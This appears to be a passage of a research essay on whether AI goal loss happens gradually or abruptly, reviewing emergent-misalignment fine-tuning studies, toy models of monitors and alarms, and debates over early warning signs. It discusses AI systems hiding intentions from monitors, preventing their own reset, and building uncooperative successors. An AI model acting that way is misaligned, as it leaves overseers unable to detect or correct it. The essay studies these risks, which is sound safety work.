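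The closest thing to a lost goal in language models is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. This order suggests that the models' behavior keeps changing as training continues, but it doesn't show whether there is a boundary along the way.

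### Language models moved back and forth

If a goal sat near a hard boundary, a model pushed across it should be hard to bring back. Rao, Gong and colleagues tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) on a model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and also in the order good, bad, good. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. An answer counted as misaligned if another model scored it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, both out of 100.

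The misaligned model recovered after 40 good examples and then stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. This apparent lasting effect of history arose because the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues equalized the lengths, the recovered model became misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal transition by tracking the direction in which the trainable weights moved. Earlier work had reported that this direction turned sharply when misalignment began. They saw a turn near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour and did not recur in later phases. In the study, behaviour changed rapidly in both directions when the data were switched abruptly, but this does not demonstrate either a soft or a hard loss.

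Huang and colleagues trained three language models, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, towards a behaviour, then away from it, then towards it again. In the second stage, behaviour quickly returned to its original level, however long the first stage had lasted. In the third stage, models that had spent longer in the first stage changed faster, even though the researchers had matched their measured behaviour at the start of that stage. This also held for emergent misalignment, so a model that seems fully recovered may need only a few steps of bad training to relapse.

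The result shows that behaviour does not capture the whole state. It could occur without a second attractor, since drift along a flat direction would also leave the weights in a different place with the same measured behaviour. Huang and colleagues attribute the faster relapse to changes in how the model distributes probability among possible answers, though they could not measure those changes directly at this scale.

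Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, did vary a numerical parameter, the coefficient β in direct preference optimization. This method trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and β sets the weight of the preferences. Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β, starting from a fresh copy each time. In Mistral-7B, the score on three logic questions was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 but negative at every other value, including 0.009. The positive scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.16. Repeated runs at β = 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so chance may explain much of the narrow band of positive scores. Another of the models, Qwen-1.5-7B, changed smoothly.

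Pollanen then compared training for 200 steps at β = 0.01 with training for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Over five pairs of runs, the average logic score was +0.29 for the runs trained only at 0.01 and −0.12 for those that started at 0.02 (p = 0.032). Pollanen calls this hysteresis. But the runs that started at 0.02 had twice as many training steps, and no run spent 400 steps at 0.01, so longer training could explain the difference. Even without this confound, the comparison would show that the score depends on training history, not that the system jumps between stable states.

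Agents can retain a change outside their weights. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) edited an agent's description of itself to favour quick, decisive answers and let it store memories of interactions that rewarded such answers. On five test tasks, a score for this trait rose from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the score was 5.4, so 68% of the shift remained. If the memories are part of the state and the description is the parameter, Tallam restored the parameter but did not give the state time to settle. Tallam did not measure whether the score would return to 2.0 as the agent accumulated new memories under the original description.

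A lag of this kind produces a loop even when only one stable state exists. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave agents a numerical emotional state and compared its paths during decline and recovery. An agent with no stored state had a loop area of zero by construction. A state that followed its input with a delay had a loop area of 4.36, and adding strong inertia raised this to 21.19.

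Whether a change counts as persistent also depends on the clock. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) changed a model's behaviour by driving single neurons. One change outlasted the intervention because the model was continuing text it had already written. The neurons had no second stable state, but on the generation clock the state is that text, so the change can still count as persistent.

In Farid's experiments on repetition loops, where a model keeps writing the same words, the chance of leaving a loop also follows the exponential law of noise-driven escape, with the sampling temperature as the noise. The longer the text is allowed to run, the lower the temperature needed to leave the loop, so these loops have no single critical temperature.

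### A test that would decide

The basic experiment is a slow two-way sweep. One could raise the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% in small steps and then lower it again. Each step must start from the previous step's final weights, because a fresh start at every value, as in Pollanen's main sweep, can't follow a branch past the point where another state appears. Training at each step should continue until the measure of the goal stops changing.

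*When Regulation Has Memory* (2026) measures hysteresis by the gap between the upward and downward paths at the same parameter value, and by the area between them. A gap measured at only one sweep speed proves little, because the speed shifts the points at which a system switches, as *Decision-Related Cognitive Signatures from Fast-Slow Dynamics* (2026) warns. Repeating the sweep at several speeds helps show how much of the gap depends on speed.

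Three equations show how. In dx/dt = p − x, the state follows the parameter p with a lag. In dx/dt = p + x − x³, which *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) uses as an example of hysteresis, there are two stable states when p is between −0.385 and 0.385. In dx/dt = p, the state drifts because nothing pulls it back. The table gives the gap halfway through a sweep of p from 0 to 1 and back for the first and third equations, and from −1 to 1 and back for the second.

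| Change in p per unit of time | Lag | Two stable states | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 750 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2.0 | 7,500 |

As the sweep slows, the gap disappears if it comes from a lag, stays the same if it comes from two stable states, and grows if it comes from a drift, until something outside the equation limits its growth. The system with two stable states still switches late if the sweep is fast. As p increases, it jumps at about p = 0.47 at the highest sweep speed and 0.39 at the lowest.

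Noise also limits how slow the sweep can be. If noise has time to carry the system back and forth between the two states, the gap closes even though both states exist. The sweep therefore has to be slow compared with recovery within a basin and fast compared with escape from it.

An experiment on a language model also needs a control run that keeps the data mix fixed for the same number of steps. Such a run would have removed the confound in Pollanen's comparison. Good and bad answers should have the same length. The measure should be continuous, such as the log-probability of chosen answers, because a pass/fail threshold can make a gradual change look like a jump.

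If the sweep finds no lasting gap, the next step is to look for the square-root growth that follows a soft pitchfork or Hopf bifurcation. The displacement has to start from zero at the boundary, because a state approaching a fold also follows a square root before it jumps. The exponent also depends on what is measured. For example, each weight in the two-layer network above varies as √(c − β), but the network's output varies as c − β. A minimum that only moves with the data would have no parameter value at which this kind of growth begins.

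The third measurement is the smallest disturbance from which the system does not recover. At a fixed mix of data, one could train briefly on bad examples only, then return to the original mix and see whether the old behaviour comes back. Repeating this with bursts of different lengths finds the threshold, which one can record as the distance the weights have moved. As the mix approaches a hard boundary, the square of this distance should fall linearly to zero, for both a fold and a subcritical pitchfork. Near a soft boundary, no such shrinking threshold exists. Unlike the cubic fit to noisy readings, this method does not require a long record, but it pushes the system out of its target state, so it is best run on a copy.

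In a network with a million weights, a random disturbance may have to be about a thousand times larger than one aimed at the edge of the basin, because a random direction has only about a thousandth of its length along any particular axis. Near a fold, the best direction to test is the one in which small disturbances die out most slowly. Both signs need testing because the nearby edge lies on only one side. If the network has flat directions, disturbances along them never die out, so these directions have to be separated from the critical one first.

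## Whether hard loss is the more dangerous kind

Experiments have not yet shown which kind of boundary, if any, a language model's goal sits near. The answer matters because a hard loss seems to give people less chance to intervene. The argument for this has five premises:

1. After a hard loss, the system ends up far from its target.
2. No small deviation comes first that an overseer could notice.
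3. Restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state.
4. Noise can trigger the loss before the system reaches the boundary.
5. Knowledge of the system near its target does not show where it will end up.

The conclusion is that, of two systems equally far from their boundaries, the one facing a hard loss leaves less room for correction.

The premises describe typical hard losses, but not all of them. Near a Bautin point, for example, the jump can be too small to matter. The conclusion is also narrower than the claim that hard loss is more dangerous, because total harm depends on how bad the new state is, how long the system stays there, and whether anyone can intervene.

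### One monitor, two systems

Suppose that harm begins when the deviation exceeds 0.1, and that a monitor raises an alarm at 0.05. In the soft system, dx/dt = μx − x³, the deviation x settles at √μ, so the alarm sounds at μ = 0.0025 and harm begins at μ = 0.01. An overseer who stops the rise in μ between these values prevents the harm. If μ rises by 0.0001 every 1,000 units of time, the overseer has 75,000 units in which to act, and a slower rise gives proportionally more time.

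The hard system, dx/dt = μx + x³ − x⁵, has no such interval. The state rests at zero when μ is just below 0, and moves to a distance of about 1 from zero when μ is just above 0. It passes 0.05 before it reaches 0.1, so the alarm still precedes the harm. But once μ is above 0, the harm follows the alarm within about 150 units of time, however slowly μ is rising. Premise 2 is therefore accurate only if it means that no small deviation lasts.

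Delay also makes the correction larger. In the soft system, returning μ below zero always brings the state back. In the hard system, μ must fall far enough for the basin of attraction to include the current state again:

| Deviation when the overseer acts | μ must fall below |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.0025 |
| 0.1 | −0.0099 |
| 0.3 | −0.082 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 |
| 0.71 or more | −0.25 |

An automatic controller that responds within a few time units could manage this hard loss almost as easily as the soft one, but a committee that meets every 1,000 time units would find the system near 1 and would have to lower μ below −0.25 to restore the target state.

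The soft system's long interval is not guaranteed either. If μ rises slowly from −0.02 and there is almost no noise, the delay described in earlier sections keeps the state near zero until μ is about 0.02. The state then moves from 0.05 to 0.1 in about 49 units, compared with about 27 for the hard system at the same μ. The soft system still returns to its target once μ is below zero, so it keeps its advantage in reversibility even when it loses most of its warning time.

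### Drift that nobody notices

A soft loss can do more harm than a jump if it stays too small to be noticed. Suppose harm accumulates at a rate equal to the deviation. A soft system that settles at a deviation of 0.04 never triggers the alarm and does 40 units of harm in 1,000 units of time. A system that jumps to a deviation of 1 does only about 20 units of harm if the overseer restores it after 20 units of time.

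People have similar concerns about AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interviewee describes loss of control as a gradual erosion of oversight, whose early signs people often dismiss as glitches. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists suddenness among the properties an event needs to prompt an effective response.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* compares hard and soft loss numerically. Its model divides the AI labour that builds new AI systems into cooperative work, which helps people oversee the next generation, and uncooperative work, which makes that oversight harder. Two paths in the model start with the same observed rate of misbehaviour, about 2.5%, and end with almost entirely uncooperative labour. On one, cooperative work suddenly starts to produce far more uncooperative systems by accident. Observed misbehaviour then rises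 sharply, because the new systems need time to develop ways of evading detection. The other path is smooth and gives no obvious signal.

The smooth path is an illustration rather than a forecast. It assumes that monitoring catches only about 7% of misbehaviour, while EleutherAI's own lower estimate is 30%. In the wider set of simulated futures, observed misbehaviour only partly predicted the outcome. About 35% of all futures ended well, compared with 60% of those where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour matched human labour. But every good path had a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's rate.

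However, better monitoring can reveal a soft drift before it does harm, whereas a jump becomes conspicuous only when the harm is already under way. With an alarm at 0.02 instead of 0.05, the overseer of the soft system learns of the drift at μ = 0.0004. Lowering the alarm threshold also extends the longest possible warning in the hard system from 150 to about 1,200 units, but only if ordinary noise does not keep triggering the alarm.

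A conspicuous failure is also useful only if people respond to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue against building superintelligent AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that people would. *Will there be warning shots?*, in the book's online supplement, suggests that even a large and fairly unambiguous shock might bring a minimal response, or one that backfires.

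A narrow target strengthens the objection. If harm starts at a deviation of 0.01, the soft system becomes harmful at μ = 0.0001, long before the alarm at 0.0025. The argument therefore also requires that the monitor can detect deviations smaller than the harmful ones. Otherwise, a soft loss gives no useful warning, although it is still easier to reverse.

This condition may become harder to meet as AI systems take on more important work. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Boaz Barak (2026) judges that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes. In the example's terms, the deviation is shrinking more slowly than the deviation people can tolerate.

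### When a gradual loss does not stay small

A soft loss can lead to a hard one. In an earlier example, dr/dt = b₁r − 0.2r³ + r⁵, a small stable oscillation appears at b₁ = 0 and disappears at b₁ = 0.01, where the system jumps. The monitor from this section raises its alarm at about b₁ = 0.0005, and harm begins at b₁ = 0.0019. The soft stage therefore gives useful warning of the jump, provided the overseer does not assume the oscillation will keep growing gradually.

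*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a social version, in which smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The disruptions move the state and also change the conditions that determine how large a shock the system can survive. The argument still holds because the final catastrophe is abrupt, but a nearby soft boundary is not enough to show that a system is safe.

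A loss can also become irreversible without any jump. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that incremental AI development, even without a single transformative advance, could erode human influence over the economy, the state and other systems to the point of existential catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the process as an effectively irreversible drift.

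This can happen in the soft system if the deviation itself makes conditions worse, for example with dμ/dt = εx². Once μ is positive, x² is close to μ, so μ grows at the rate εμ. If an overseer can lower μ at a rate of at most c, the overseer can reverse this growth only while μ is below c/ε. With ε = 0.001 and c = 0.00001, the limit is μ = 0.01, where the deviation is just 0.1. Nothing abrupt happens at this limit, but beyond it the overseer can only slow the growth.

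Soft loss is reversible only if someone outside the system can still control the parameter, and a gradual process can take that control away. This is the most serious objection to treating soft loss as the safe kind. If fewer people held positions of influence, for example, fewer would be able to restore the influence that was lost.

A gradual loss may also be fast. In many of the futures EleutherAI simulated, uncooperative work exceeded 20% of AI labour. In the fastest quarter of these, it did so within about five months of AI labour matching human labour.

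### A harmless destination, or a way back

A system can move far from its target state without causing harm. A circuit breaker switches off abruptly and stays off until someone resets it, as its designers intended. An AI system that suddenly produces only nonsense is also far from its target, but it is useless rather than dangerous, and its users will notice.

This objection shows that the argument also needs the premise that the distant state is harmful. Designers can sometimes make sure it isn't, as they do with a circuit breaker. But they have to build or test for a safe distant state, because they can't infer it from the behaviour near the target.

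A system that people can stop and reset does not need to be mathematically reversible. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a plan called Bumpers that takes this approach. Developers repeat their alignment process until they no longer see signs of misalignment. They keep monitoring the system after deployment and return to an earlier step if substantial warning signs appear.

If the conditions that caused the loss remain, a reset is only a temporary fix. It also restores only what the developers saved, so reloading an agent's old weights does not recover files it deleted or money it sent. Finally, a reset works only if the system cannot prevent it, and a sufficiently capable AI might be able to.

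Hysteresis can also protect a good state. If the far state in the hard system is the desirable one, a system that has reached it stays there until μ falls to −0.25. The bowed state of a soft system shrinks to nothing as μ falls to 0. Developers might therefore want a hard transition into good behaviour, so that moderate changes in conditions could not undo it.

This is an advantage, but the good state now has its own hard boundary at μ = −0.25. Hysteresis thus increases the distance to the boundary, whereas the argument is about systems at equal distances from their boundaries.

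A self-reinforcing process does not always provide this protection. In EleutherAI's model, cooperative AI tends to build cooperative successors, and uncooperative AI tends to build uncooperative ones. But at the central settings, the long-run uncooperative share is about 25% even if it starts lower, because cooperative work keeps producing some uncooperative systems by accident.

### Will AI failures appear early enough?

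Much current safety work at AI companies assumes that developers will be able to find and correct failures as systems improve. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this assumption "approximate continuity" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where they set it out for Google DeepMind. They expect general capabilities to grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, so developers can test their methods repeatedly and detect mistaken assumptions along the way. Occasional jumps are acceptable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general, but less predictable progress requires wider safety margins. They do not assume that progress will be slow in calendar time, since AI may accelerate research.

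As evidence, they cite a study that predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. The study supports the claim that capabilities grow smoothly, but capability corresponds more closely to μ than to x. In the monitoring example, μ rises smoothly in both systems, but only one of them jumps. Smooth capability growth lets developers approach a boundary in small steps, but it doesn't make the boundary soft. *Continuity Assumptions* likewise warns that continuity does not imply safety.

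Barak makes the stronger assumption that the argument requires. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he expects models' tendency to covertly pursue misaligned goals to change continuously from one generation to the next. People would then see growing failures well before an AI could cause a global catastrophe. Barak accepts that they might explain these failures away, but humanity would then have had many chances and missed them all. He also doubts that one extra training step could suddenly make a model misaligned, unless it broke the model in an obvious way.

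Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is similarly optimistic. He says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can adapt their safeguards incrementally as models improve.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide AI development at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone. Developers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it. They compare this to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to find out how he would behave as the real dictator of a country. The town's residents can still stop him, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence.

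They do not rule out warning signs. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* discusses the *Titan* submersible, whose operator, OceanGate, relied on sensors to monitor the carbon-fibre hull. In 2018 the company's director of marine operations warned that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company understood what the change meant, and OceanGate did not treat it as an emergency. A few more deep dives went well, but in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

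The dispute is therefore about premise 2. Barak expects small deviations to come first and researchers to learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some signs may come first but doubt that anyone could use them to predict what a much more capable AI will do. They disagree less about how bad the worst case could be, since Barak agrees that AI systems deeply integrated into infrastructure could cause damage up to extinction if they all suddenly turned malicious.

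The point that Yudkowsky and Soares describe also may not be a stability boundary. An AI could have had the wrong goal from the start and behaved well only because misbehaving would not have succeeded. When it gains enough power, its behaviour changes abruptly although its goal stays the same. This is neither a soft nor a hard loss of the goal, and softening a stability boundary, for example with cubic feedback, would not prevent it.

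A gradual change in the goal could also come without warning if the AI conceals it. A participant in the discussion of Barak's essay imagines that AIs can reliably hide their intentions above some capability level, but can take over only above a much higher one. Researchers could then study misaligned AIs only below the first level, but would need methods that work above the second. In the monitoring example, this would be a soft loss with a monitor that stops working at some value of μ.

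Barak recognizes this risk in his 2026 essay. He reports no very significant scheming or collusion in models so far, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. He writes that if models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. So his case against premise 2 depends on monitoring continuing to work, as well as on gradual change.

*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* takes a position between the two. It agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody can test a solution for superintelligent AI in advance, but argues that people can influence how much they learn along the way. Developers could make each model they test only slightly more powerful than the last, wait until they understand the results before taking the next step, and build defences that limit the damage from failures.

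How much each of these measures helps depends on the type of boundary. Small steps keep failures small only if the boundary is soft. At a hard boundary, small steps still give developers more chances to measure how quickly the system recovers from disturbances before it crosses, but only the defences limit the damage afterwards.
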